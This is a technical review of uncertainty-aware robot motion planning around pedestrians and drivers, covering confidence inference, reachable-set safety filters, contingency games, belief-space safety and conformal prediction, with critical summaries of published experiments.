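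For a planned position x_R, let H_E(x_R) contain every position of the person that would mean a collision with the robot somewhere in its box. Here it is a rectangle around x_R, larger than the 0.3-metre collision square by the width of the box in each direction. Then

P(collision at time τ) ≤ P( x_H(τ) ∈ H_E(x_R(τ)) )

and the planner rejects any point where the right-hand side exceeds 1%. The certificate combines a worst-case statement about the robot with a probabilistic one about the person, so it can be no better than the forecast of her movements.

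It is also weaker for a whole flight than for a single moment. The exact probability of a collision at some time during the flight depends on all her possible paths, which would take too long to compute. The planner uses the riskiest single moment instead:

P(collision during the flight) ≈ max over τ of P( x_H(τ) ∈ H_E(x_R(τ)) )

Suppose a plan has ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each. It passes the 1% test, but if the ten risks were independent, the total risk would be 8.6%. They aren't independent, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. Fisac and colleagues consider it too conservative to assume independence. They acknowledge that their own approximation tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on the robot to replan as new forecasts arrive.

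### Spilled coffee and an unknown goal

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on motion-capture recordings of 16 people, who each walked in three set-ups, for a total of 48 walks. They replayed the recordings with a simulated quadcopter flying to a goal in the same space. They compared inferred β with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10, and measured the quadcopter's closest approach to the person and its travel time.

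In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew. All three versions did about equally well on both measures, so inferring β did no harm where the model was right. The second set-up added a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot with inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two versions with fixed β, which came closer to the person. In the third, people walked a triangle, first to two known goals and then back to the start, which wasn't on the robot's list of goals. The closest approaches were similar for all three versions, but the robot with inferred β was "several seconds faster" than the other two.

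The robot with β fixed at 10 came too close, as expected. The robot with β = 0.05 should have been cautious, but it also came closer than the robot with inferred β. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a probability threshold can fail to keep the robot away from a person when the forecast is spread over a wide area. Suppose the person could be anywhere in a disc of radius 2 metres two seconds from now, with equal probability. A square of side 0.3 metres then holds about 0.7% of the probability wherever it lies in the disc. This is below the 1% threshold, so before any allowance for tracking error, the planner could send the robot straight through the middle of the disc.

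The people in the recordings could not react to a simulated quadcopter, so the test suited the method's assumption that people don't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

### Keeping every likely action

Bansal and colleagues apply a threshold to actions as well as places. Their robust predictor keeps every action that has at least probability δ under the current belief b, drops the rest, and treats the ones it keeps as equally possible:

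U_H(x_H, b) = { u_H : P(u_H | x_H, b) ≥ δ }

The forecast is the reachable set under these actions. In the example with seven headings and δ = 0.05, a robot that is sure that β = 2 keeps the straight line and the two headings at 15°. At β = 1 it also keeps those at 30°, and at β = 0 it keeps all seven. If the shopper's goal is far away and she walks at 1 metre a second, the forecast for two seconds ahead extends 0.52 metres to either side of her line at β = 2, 1 metre at β = 1 and 1.41 metres at β = 0. Falling confidence now always leaves the robot less floor space, provided that δ is small enough for the number of actions. With 21 headings, each would have probability 0.048 at β = 0, and a threshold of 0.05 would drop them all.

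The set is usually larger than one that leaves out improbable places. At β = 1, three steps in a row at 30° to the same side have a probability of about 0.0003, but each step on its own passes the threshold, so the robot has to stay clear of the spot where the steps lead. The set also contains no probabilities, so the planner can't accept a 1% risk within it.

In return, the robot no longer needs accurate probabilities. Bansal and colleagues require only that every action with probability at least δ for the real person also has probability at least δ under the robot's belief. The reachable set then contains every place she can get to by such actions. A robot that believes in β = 1 is protected against a shopper who behaves as if β were 2, since it keeps all the headings she is likely to use. A robot that believes in β = 2 has no such protection against someone who walks at random, because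 it has dropped four headings, each of which she takes one time in seven. The method can therefore still fail when the robot is overconfident.

Bansal and colleagues tested the robust predictor on a person who walks straight between two modelled goals. The full Bayesian predictor assigned too little probability to where she was actually going, and the robot collided with her in simulation. But walking straight was still a fairly likely action under either goal, so the robust predictor kept it even at δ = 0.2, and the robot passed her safely. Trials with a small wheeled robot and a human participant gave the same result.

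Setting the threshold δ too high makes the forecast overconfident again. The predictor computes how the robot's belief would change after each action it keeps, then uses the updated belief to select which actions to keep next. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to one of two goals. With a high δ, the predictor at first keeps only steps towards that goal. Each predicted step makes the goal seem more certain, so the forecast keeps narrowing before the person has moved. At δ = 0.1, the predictor also keeps steps towards the other goal, and the forecast covers both.

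### Drivers who make room

Both of these predictors assume that the person ignores the robot. On a road this makes the robot too cautious, because drivers often slow down to let another car merge. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, describe the encounter as a game with a leader and a follower. A driver who follows plans her trajectory around the robot's, while one who leads expects the robot to adapt to hers. In both roles she is noisily rational, and her reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, comfort, progress and avoiding a collision, with weights fitted to recorded driving. The robot infers both her role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. A distracted driver fits neither role, so the robot's belief shifts to low β for both.

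Tian and colleagues feed this forecast into a worst-case safety filter. They discard every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less, find the most extreme accelerations and turning rates in the rest, and use these as the limits of U_H. Within these limits, the filter still treats the driver as an opponent trying to cause a crash. As confidence falls, the limits widen towards the full range of what her car can do.

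Simulations compared this filter with one that always uses the full physical limits. The table shows how often each filter overrode the robot's planner, with each entry averaged over 20 interactions.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full limits | Roundabout, inferred limits | Highway, full limits | Highway, inferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
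| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither filter had any collisions. The inferred limits removed most of the overrides when the driver played the game. When the driver ignored the robot, the filter behaved almost exactly like the worst-case version. Twenty runs are too few to say much about safety, however, because a filter that fails in one interaction out of ten would get through 20 without a collision about 12% of the time.

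Two further tests each removed one part of the method. When the robot inferred only the driver's role and trusted the model completely, the collision rate with the distracted driver was 25%. When it inferred β but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, it never crashed, but its override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, slightly above the rate with full physical limits. That model can't explain why a driver would yield, so the robot's confidence in it stays low throughout. Inferring β therefore guards against a bad model by returning the robot to worst-case planning, but the robot gains room to maneuver only when the model is good. How to tell good models from bad ones is a separate dispute.

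Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. As a benchmark, they computed the unsafe states in hindsight, using only the range of controls the other driver actually used. The inferred limits gave unsafe sets much closer in size to this benchmark than the full physical limits did. Human drivers also entered these sets less often than those from the full limits, but they still entered them, and even the benchmark was stricter than actual human driving. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how they construct the limits and to the assumption that the other driver acts as an opponent. The replay shows how cautious the filter is compared with human drivers, but not how many crashes it would prevent, because recorded cars can't respond.

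### Changing the reachable set during an encounter

Whenever β changes, U_H changes too, and the robot needs a new reachable set before it can act on it. Solving for one on a grid takes too long to do on the move. Tian and colleagues computed a bank of sets beforehand, for various limits on the driver's controls, and had the robot look up the nearest match. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, replace the bank with a continuous family. They add β to the state as an extra coordinate that never changes by itself:

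ẋ = f(x, u_R, u_H),  β̇ = 0

and solve the enlarged problem once, before deployment. This gives a value function V(x, t; β), from which the robot can read off the set for any β it infers.

Each parameter adds a coordinate, and grids become impractical beyond about six coordinates. Borquez and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate V, penalising it wherever its output violates the continuous-time form of the Isaacs equation or the known value at the final time. For a pursuit between two vehicles, with one added parameter, training took an hour and a quarter on a single graphics card, hardly longer than without the parameter. In another simulation, a robot crosses paths with a pedestrian. Her headings cluster around the direction of her goal, more loosely when β is low, and U_H covers 95% of that distribution. When she swerves around an obstacle that the robot doesn't know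 about, β falls, the set expands, and the robot swerves as well. Borquez and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the learned sets, so this method also lacks the proof that comes with an exact V.

The same construction works without a reward function. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, start from Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's acceleration and steering from the road layout and the recent movements of nearby cars. It outputs a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which they rescale:

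u_H ~ N(μ, Σ/β),  with β_low ≤ β ≤ 1

Here β measures how much the robot relies on the predictor, rather than rationality. At β = 1 the robot uses the network's prediction unchanged, and lower values widen the distribution around the same mean. The robot infers β as before, by checking which spread fits the controls it observes. The full problem has 14 coordinates, and checking the learned set for a collision takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

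*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the forecast for people on foot. The original calculation runs through every combination of β, goal and action at each step, on a grid of positions. Fisac and colleagues had named sampling as a possible next step. Lu and colleagues make 8,192 copies of the person's current position and draw a value of β and a goal for each copy from the robot's belief. At every step, they draw an action for each copy from the noisily rational model and move the copy accordingly. The share of copies in a grid cell, after some smoothing, is the predicted probability that the person will be there. The copies don't affect each other, so a graphics processor can move them all at once.

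On a graphics processor, a forecast of ten steps for one person took 0.008 seconds, or about 125 forecasts a second. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over plain Python code on an ordinary processor, which took 2.493 seconds. Compiled code on the same ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29. That factor still matters at walking pace because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a person walking at 1.42 metres a second and a robot approaching at 1 metre a second get 0.24 metres closer in a tenth of a second.

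In tests, the method ran on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between goals and the robot didn't know which goal each person was heading for. With five people and 21 possible goals, the robot made 11 forecasts a second and drove at 0.7 metres a second on average. With two people, eight goals and a controller that replanned 30 times a second, it made 45 forecasts a second and reached 1.1 metres a second.

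The tests also exposed problems that faster computing does not solve. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues made the forecasts rule out fast movement by anyone standing still, which frees some space for the robot but adds an assumption that β doesn't check. They also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. People often adjusted their paths to the robot, as drivers do in Tian and colleagues' game, but this model assumes they don't.

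### After the surprise

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that confidence falls only after the person has done something unlikely under the model. Until then the robot relies on a narrow forecast, which may lead it to stand close to her. With δ = 0.05, a robot that is sure of β = 2 does not guard against a 45° turn. The forecast widens after the shopper makes one, which is in time for the next such turn but too late for the first.

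The researchers who defend this approach accept that surprises will happen. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, write that no model is ever perfect and that an agent "can always move unexpectedly". Fisac and colleagues reply that because the robot updates its belief very quickly and replans continually, it can abandon a plan as soon as the estimated risk rises, before a collision.

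Nakamura and Bansal provide the clearest evidence for this reply, from two scenes in a public driving dataset. In one, a car at rest in the rightmost lane starts a U-turn while a simulated self-driving car approaches the intersection at 21 metres a second. Trajectron++ predicts that the other car will stay still or creep forward. Without inferring β, the self-driving car detects the danger 10.49 metres before the stop line. It needs 22 metres to stop, even braking at 10 m/s², so it crashes in the intersection. With inferred β, it detects the danger at 52.46 metres, two seconds earlier, and brakes at a moderate 4.2 m/s². In the other scene, a driver pulls out past a stop sign, and Trajectron++ fails to predict this because the cars around hers stay still. The self-driving car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the line with inferred β and 5.83 metres before it without, and again avoids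 a crash only with inferred β.

Two scenes are not much evidence, especially as Nakamura and Bansal picked them because the predictor was likely to fail there and tuned β_low by hand on the same two. Their ranges of controls are also narrower than the word "assurance" suggests. Each range covers the central 7.5% of the rescaled distribution. Even at their lowest setting, β_low = 0.03, that is only about 41% of the original predictor's distribution for steering or acceleration at any one moment. The reachable set can still be large, because it includes the states the driver could reach by holding the most extreme of these controls for three seconds.

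The warning came in time in both scenes because the other car began to behave oddly while the robot was still about 50 metres away. Distances in a shop aisle are much shorter. Suppose the robot has left the shopper half a metre because β was high, and she turns towards it at 45° while walking at 1.4 metres a second. She closes the gap in about half a second. A computer that makes 125 forecasts a second uses very little of that time. The robot needs most of it to observe enough of her turn to recognise it, and then to brake.

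Going back to the worst case after a surprise doesn't restore the worst-case guarantee either, because a state that was safe under the narrow limits may be unsafe under the wide ones. Borquez and colleagues show the same problem with a different cause. In their pursuit example, the escaping vehicle suddenly loses half its turning ability, and its current state, safe a moment earlier, becomes unsafe. With the updated value function it narrowly avoids a collision, but only because it regains full steering in time, whereas a shopper who has surprised the robot may not become predictable again soon enough.

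To guarantee safety the first time a person moves unexpectedly, the robot would have to stay within the safe set for the wide limits from the start, as the worst-case filter does. Without that guarantee, designers can still add some caution by keeping some probability on unlikely headings. If the robot mixes 10% of the uniform distribution into its belief at every step, it still gives each 45° heading a probability of about 1% after a shopper takes ten steps straight ahead. A threshold of δ = 0.05 would drop those headings anyway, while a threshold of 0.005 would keep them but make the robot leave more room around every shopper who walks straight on.

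## Counting on what the robot will learn during the encounter

Suppose the aisle splits around a display, and the shopper coming towards the robot will pass the display on one side or the other. The robot is 3 metres from the display, moves at 1 metre a second and can brake at 1 metre a second squared. It can't yet tell which side she will take, but her steps will make it clear in two seconds. If the robot plans as though it will never find out, it has to plan a stop, because she could block either side. If it spreads the braking evenly over the 3 metres, it starts to slow down now and is moving at 0.67 metres a second when it finds out where she is going. It didn't need to slow down, because at full speed it would still have had a metre left by then, enough to steer to the free side or to stop.

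*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that most methods for safe interaction are too cautious in this way because they ignore the robot's ability to learn. For example, Tian and colleagues' filter changes the limits it assumes on the other driver's behavior whenever the robot's confidence changes, but each time it computes the safe set as if those limits would stay the same for the rest of the encounter.

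### One opening, several continuations

A contingency plan makes use of what the robot is about to learn. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, work one out for a car approaching a jaywalker who is in the middle of the road and may be heading for either side. The car plans one trajectory for each hypothesis θ about where she wants to go:

minimise Σ_θ b(θ) J(z_R^θ, z_H^θ)

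subject to h_θ(z_R^θ, z_H^θ) ≥ 0 for every θ,

and u_R^θ(t) the same for every θ at all steps t < t_b

Here z_R^θ and z_H^θ are the trajectories of the car and the pedestrian under θ, and J is the car's cost function, which penalizes things like hard braking and lost progress. The condition h_θ ≥ 0 rules out collisions under θ. The last line forces the car to use the same controls under every hypothesis until the branching time t_b, because the car won't know which is true before then.

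The belief b(θ) appears only in the cost. If the car assigns a 1% probability to the pedestrian turning back, that possibility hardly affects how smoothly it plans to drive. The plan must still avoid hitting her if she does turn back, though the ride may then be uncomfortable.

Peters and colleagues call this a game because the pedestrian responds to the car. For each θ, a separate version of her minimises her own cost, given the trajectory the car has planned for that θ. A solution is an equilibrium, in which neither the car nor any version of the pedestrian could do better by changing only their own trajectory. Peters and colleagues turn the equilibrium conditions into one system of equations and inequalities that existing software can solve. An exact model of learning would let the belief change after every step, depending on what the car and the pedestrian had done, but it is generally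 intractable. A contingency game instead keeps the belief fixed until t_b, when it jumps to certainty.

When t_b = 1, the trajectories share no controls. The car has the best plan for each side but can follow only one, so in practice it picks the likelier side and makes the narrowed assumption from the start. If it considers both sides equally likely, it is on a collision course half the time. When t_b is at the end of the horizon, the plan never branches. The car then makes the cautious assumption throughout and needs a single sequence of controls that is safe whichever way she goes. It brakes hard because she might block either side.

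Between these extremes, the car can drive on gently while it waits to find out which way the pedestrian will go. Peters and colleagues computed plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian, each covering 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. Plans that branched at step 5 had a lower average cost than plans that never branched. The cost was particularly low when the pedestrian started near the centre of the road, because whichever way she went, the car's path would be clear by the time it arrived.

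They then simulated whole six-second encounters, in which the car updated its belief and replanned at every step. They varied the noise in the car's model of the pedestrian to change how fast it learned. They also tested a second scenario, in which a car overtakes another that may be about to change lanes. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in less than 1% of runs. The contingency planner also had lower costs than the planner that didn't account for future learning. In one jaywalking run, the first observations pointed to the wrong side. The planner that used only the more likely hypothesis hit the pedestrian, and the fully cautious one braked until the uncertainty was resolved, while the contingency planner stayed safe with gentler braking.

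The simulated people acted according to the same kind of game that the car was solving, and their real intention was always one of the two the car considered. The results therefore show how much a robot gains by anticipating what it will learn, but only when its model of people is right. They don't cover a pedestrian who does something that fits neither hypothesis, such as stopping to pick up her hat.

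### How soon will the robot know?

The robot has to estimate t_b before it has learned anything. Peters and colleagues take the pedestrian's predicted path under each hypothesis and feed it to the belief update as if the car had already observed it. Then they look for the step at which the belief is firm enough:

t_b = max over θ of min{ k ≥ 2 : H(belief after k predicted steps under θ) ≤ ε }

H is the entropy of the belief, scaled to be 1 when all hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. Taking the maximum over θ makes the planned wait long enough to confirm whichever hypothesis would take longest. ε is 0.25, which with two hypotheses means a belief of about 96% in one of them.

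Suppose the robot in the aisle assigns probability 0.8 to the shopper going right, and each step she takes is three times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the other. The robot needs two steps to reach 96% confidence if she goes right, but five if she goes left, because the evidence must first overcome its initial belief. The branching time is therefore five steps, or one second at 0.2 seconds a step.

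This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the person follows her predicted path perfectly and never changes her plan. A shopper who dawdles gives the robot less information per step. Entropy also measures only the robot's confidence, so it can be low when the robot is wrong. If the robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of "right", the odds are still 111 to 1 after the person takes two steps to the left, and the uncertainty counts as resolved under the formula. A planner that had to guarantee safety would need the worst-case time-to-learn.

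Researchers disagree about how much an error in t_b matters. *RACP* (2024), which describes another contingency planner for automated driving, argues that the planner doesn't need an exact branching time because it keeps updating its belief and replanning. Peters and colleagues' results partly support this. A contingency planner that always assumed it would be certain by the next step also failed in less than 1% of runs, but it had higher costs than one using the estimated t_b. Costs were lower still with an "oracle" that worked out the true branching time in hindsight, so better estimates would save some effort.

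In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) call the calculation of an optimal branching time an unresolved question. They point out that a robot can also wait too long. The robot in the aisle needs half a metre to stop, so at full speed it can delay its decision for at most 2.5 seconds. If it will need three seconds to work out what the shopper wants, it has to slow down now. Bouzidi and colleagues use a car's reachable sets to compute this limit, which is the last moment at which the car can still carry out every continuation without exceeding its acceleration limits.

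In one simulated intersection with 12 other road users, the car needed 1.7 seconds to become certain enough to decide but could keep its preferred continuations open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the more ambitious continuation with a more conservative one that allowed a later decision, and the car completed the turn. Without this check, the same planner had no feasible plan left and the car failed to cross safely.

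Bouzidi and colleagues also tested the value of branching itself in 100 simulated merges into traffic. A planner that followed only the most likely prediction completed 87 merges, gave up on 7 and crashed in 6. One that looked for a single plan compatible with four predictions never crashed, but it gave up 13 times. The branching planner completed 96, gave up on 4 and didn't crash. It averaged 8.2 metres a second, compared with 6.4 for the planner that looked for a single compatible plan. Without the limit on the branching time, it completed only two fewer merges, so the limit mattered much less here than at the intersection.

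### People whose intentions become clear at different times

A single branching time is awkward when there are several people. If one shopper is about to pass the display and another is ten steps behind her, the robot will know where the first is going long before it knows where the second is. Branching as soon as it knows about the first assumes certainty about the second that the robot doesn't have, while waiting until it knows about both ignores what it has already learned about the first.

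Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, published in September, give the plan several branching times. With two people who can each go left or right, there are four combinations. All four trajectories share their controls until the robot has read the first person. Then they split into two pairs, and each pair stays together until the robot has read the second person. For a group of combinations Θ_v that the robot can't yet tell apart, the condition is:

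u_R^θ(t) the same for every θ in Θ_v, at all steps t < t_v

The number of combinations doubles with each extra person who has two options. To keep the problem manageable, Lechardoy and colleagues solve a separate game for each combination, in parallel on different processor cores. They then adjust the shared parts of the trajectories so that they agree, and repeat.

They tested the planner in 100 randomised simulations of a robot that has to pass two people crossing a road, one behind the other, with the second setting off later. The new planner, which has several branching times, succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 66% for the older version, which has one. The average time to compute a plan fell from 1.72 seconds to 0.46, although both versions ran the same number of solver rounds at each step. In the 62 runs that both completed, the new planner's cost was 15% lower and its controls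 varied 26% less. It must therefore have failed in four runs that the older version completed.

In some of the failures, the robot prepared too little for the second person, found no way past, and stopped. In others, the solver didn't bring the shared parts into agreement in time, and the robot broke a safety constraint. Lechardoy and colleagues can't guarantee that the solver converges from any starting point, or that the result is an equilibrium. The simulation also advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the planner takes 0.46 seconds, so it is still too slow to replan at every step on a real robot.

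The planner also still has to take estimated branching times as given. Lechardoy and colleagues apply Peters and colleagues' entropy formula to each person in turn and update the times between plans, but the times stay fixed while the solver works. In a larger demonstration with four other cars on a highway, they set the times in advance, at steps 5, 7, 9 and 11. The estimate's weaknesses therefore remain, and more estimates can now be wrong.

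### Acting to find out

A contingency game fixes the time t_b at which the robot becomes certain, regardless of what the robot does before then. But the robot's movements can affect how quickly it learns. If it edges to one side of the aisle, the shopper may step to the other and resolve the robot's uncertainty early. Control theorists, who have studied this problem since 1960, call it dual control because the same action both moves the system and provides information about it.

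Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, start from the exact problem, in which the lowest expected cost from a state x with belief b is

V_k(x, b) = min over u_R of { cost(x, u_R) + E[ V_{k+1}(x′, b′) ] }

The next belief b′ depends on what the person does, which may depend on u_R. A robot that minimises this cost therefore probes the person when the information is worth the effort, without needing a separate reward for learning. The exact calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases, because every possible action leads to a different belief and each belief needs its own plan. Hu and Fisac instead sample a small number of futures and update the belief only in the first few steps of each.

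In one simulation, a car had to overtake a driver without knowing which lane he preferred or whether he was paying attention. With the probing planner, the car passed him within 6 seconds. With a planner that only observed, it was still behind him after 10 seconds because it never learned that he was willing to make room. In another run, the driver's preference changed halfway through. The probing car had approached along the centre of the road, where it could learn more about him and had space to escape, and it avoided him. The cars that didn't probe collided with him.

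This doesn't guarantee safety. The planner penalized collisions heavily instead of ruling them out, and Hu and Fisac say only that its collision rate stayed below 15% at the most aggressive setting. The planner also took 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step with one other person, and four seconds with three.

### A safe set that includes the belief

To get a guarantee, Hu and colleagues return to the worst-case game and add learning to it. Their state is the pair (x, b), the physical state together with the robot's belief. For each hypothesis θ there is a set U_θ(x) of actions that a person of that type might take. The inferred bound combines the sets of all hypotheses that the robot still considers likely enough:

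Û_H(x, b) = the union of U_θ(x) over every θ with b(θ) ≥ ε_θ

The designer chooses the threshold ε_θ. The Isaacs equation then becomes, in the form that Hu gives for a safety filter:

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in Û_H(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

where x′ is the next physical state and b′ is the belief after the robot has seen u_H. The person's action now has two effects. It moves her, and it changes what the robot believes, which determines what she may do next. As the robot's opponent in the game, she can use both effects against it.

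With a threshold of 0.2, the car must allow for a Segway rider's speed of 8 metres a second only while it assigns a probability of at least 0.2 to the person being a rider. Below that, it only has to allow for a pedestrian's 2 metres a second. But a few more steps might raise the probability above 0.2 again, and the car would immediately have to allow for the higher speed. The equation accounts for this, so the car uses the extra room only where it could still avoid the person if that happened. A planner that permanently rules out the rider doesn't have this protection.

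The proof from the worst-case game carries over. From any state with V(x, b) ≥ 0, the robot has a policy that keeps it out of the failure set for all time, provided that

u_H(t) ∈ Û_H(x_t, b_t) at every step t

Hu and colleagues call this condition the inference hypothesis. It holds if a person never does anything that only the types the robot has ruled out would do. Nothing physically prevents a person from violating it. For example, a rider the car has mistaken for a pedestrian can still speed up.

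### A thousand simulated crossings

Hu and colleagues could solve the equation on a grid in a simplified version of the crossing with five coordinates. They compared four policies over 1,000 trials, first with a person who obeyed the inference hypothesis at a threshold of 0.2. In a second set of trials, the person could also take actions from types that the car considered only 5% likely.

| What the car guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken |
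|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest type only | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Types above the threshold, ignoring future learning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Every type, always | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| The inferred bound, including future learning | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

When the hypothesis held, the belief-space policy was as safe as the worst-case policy and nearly as fast as the one based on a best guess. This is the clearest evidence for counting on future learning, because exact solutions make other explanations unlikely.

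The full version has 18 coordinates: seven for the physical state, two for the person's type and nine for where she might be going. That is too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks. They report 1,000 trials against an adversary trained the same way. With the belief-space filter, the car was safe in 94.3% of trials and completed the task in 99.8%. With a filter without beliefs, it was safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%.

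Completion here seems to mean only that the trial didn't run past 10 seconds, since the completion rate is higher than the safety rate. The 2023 results, which contain the same failure rates, count failures and timeouts together. By that count, the car got across safely and in time in 94.1% of trials with beliefs and 15.4% without, a larger advantage than in the completion rates.

However, some of this advantage probably comes from the training. The worst-case policy in the simplified version never failed, while its neural counterpart failed in more than a fifth of trials, even though it also guards against every type. Smaller sets of actions may be easier for a network to learn to handle. A learned V is also unproven, with or without beliefs.

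### Actions outside the inferred bound

In those 1,000 trials, the simulation kept the adversary's actions inside the inferred bound. Hu and colleagues also ran trials without this restriction, and trials with two other simulated people. The table gives the failure rates.

| Simulated person | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary kept inside the inferred bound | 22.3% | 5.7% |
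| The same adversary, free to leave it | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Noisy walker heading for a goal | 5.2% | 0.5% |

When the adversary could leave the bound, the belief-space policy's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%, more than four times the 8.1% rate of the policy without beliefs. The policy without beliefs failed less often against this freer adversary than against the bounded one, which is odd, since more freedom should only help an opponent. This suggests the trained adversary was not the worst possible one for that policy, so the 8.1% may be too low. But the rise in the belief-space policy's failure rate is large enough to leave little doubt that its safety depends on the inference hypothesis.

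An adversary can directly interfere with the car's learning. In the direction that matters, the car expects a pedestrian's velocity to centre on 0 and a rider's on −4 metres a second. If the car allows the same spread around both, a velocity of −2 is equally likely for both types, so someone who keeps moving at −2 never changes the car's belief about her type. Hu found that the trained adversary did something similar and kept the belief close to one half. In a trial that Hu and colleagues describe, the adversary alternated between moving like a pedestrian and like a rider. The car turned left, and the adversary moved to block it in a direction no rider could go. The car could then tell that the adversary was a pedestrian, and it passed safely on the other side.

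An even belief doesn't by itself violate the inference hypothesis. Both types have probability one half, which is above the threshold, so the bound is as wide as the worst-case one. The car loses the benefit of learning but keeps the guarantee. However, the true type can then quickly fall below the threshold. If a rider makes two movements that are each three times as likely for a pedestrian, the probability that he is a rider falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the car stops allowing for his full speed. If he then accelerates to 8 metres a second and the car takes half a second to correct its belief, he travels 4 metres where the car allowed for 1.

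If the car's belief is spread evenly over nine possible goals, each has a probability of 0.11, not far above the 0.05 threshold that Hu and colleagues use for goals. Two steps that are each half as likely under the true goal as under the others lower the true goal's probability to 0.03. An adversary who keeps the car uncertain about her goal is therefore always close to being able to act outside the bound.

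In Hu's later simulations, the person left the inferred bound in 475 of 20,000 runs that started inside the learned safe set. Of those 475 runs, 338 (71%) ended in a failure, compared with about 0.5% of the runs in which the bound held. Hu uses such counts to certify the filter statistically.

Shoppers rarely try to deceive a robot, and the noisy walker in the table caused few failures. But an honest person can still act outside the bound by accident, like a shopper who remembers the cereal after the robot has stopped considering it as a goal. So the first surprise is still a problem, as it is when the robot infers β. The robot can prepare for the chance that a hypothesis might gradually regain probability, but not for a person who acts on that hypothesis while its probability is still below the threshold.

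The robot may still recover when a person acts outside the bound. Hu and colleagues simulated a car that started with a 92% belief that the person would not cross the road, and with every other goal below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and later turned around abruptly, outside the bound. With the belief-space policy, the car restored the dropped goals quickly enough to avoid her. It hit her both with the policy that relied on the most likely hypothesis and with the one that permanently dropped the others. With the worst-case policy, it stopped and never got past her. This single scenario shows only that a violation of the bound need not end in a crash.

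A predictor trained on real traffic can be just as easy to mislead. Hu and colleagues replaced the Bayesian update with Motion Transformer, a neural network that forecasts several possible paths for each car, and trained an adversary against it at one intersection. Small deviations from the expected driving shifted the forecasts sharply within a short time. The belief-space policy still got through the intersection, while a planner that relied on each new forecast crashed.

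Lowering ε_θ makes violations rarer. At zero, the robot never drops a hypothesis, so the policy is the worst-case one again. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε_θ by testing the robot's inference on a large dataset. The guarantee, which began as a proof about every allowed action, then depends on how often people in the data did something the robot had ruled out.

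## Calibrating safety on observed behaviour

A robot can be safe around shoppers without an accurate model of their preferences, as long as it accounts for how far they tend to stray from its forecasts. Designers who take this view let the robot use any forecast, even a wrong one. They compare the forecasts with how people actually walked, then use conformal prediction to calculate how much clearance to add to cover the errors. A poor model of preferences makes the errors larger and leaves the robot less room to move, but a person is no more likely to end up outside the predicted area and its added clearance.

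### Turning errors into a radius

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, take as their starting point. The designer builds a predictor, then tests it on recorded walks that played no part in building it. The score of each walk is the largest distance, at any moment, between the predicted position ŷ and the real position y:

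s = max over t of ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

With N held-out walks and an accepted miss rate α, the radius r is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose nine walks have scores of 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.90 metres, and the designer accepts a miss rate of 20%. Then k is 8 and r is 0.55 metres. If the robot and the shopper touch when their centres are less than 0.5 metres apart, the robot must stay at least 1.05 metres from her predicted position throughout the encounter. For a miss rate of 10%, k is 9 and the clearance grows to 1.40 metres. For 5%, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the method returns an infinite radius. For a finite radius, the designer needs at least 19 walks for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%.

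The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the next shopper's walk resembles the nine recorded ones, her score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten walks. She stays within 0.55 metres of the forecast if her score is one of the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. This probability holds for any predictor and whatever she wants, and it covers the whole encounter because each score is the largest error in a walk. Fisac and colleagues' 1% threshold applied to one moment at a time.

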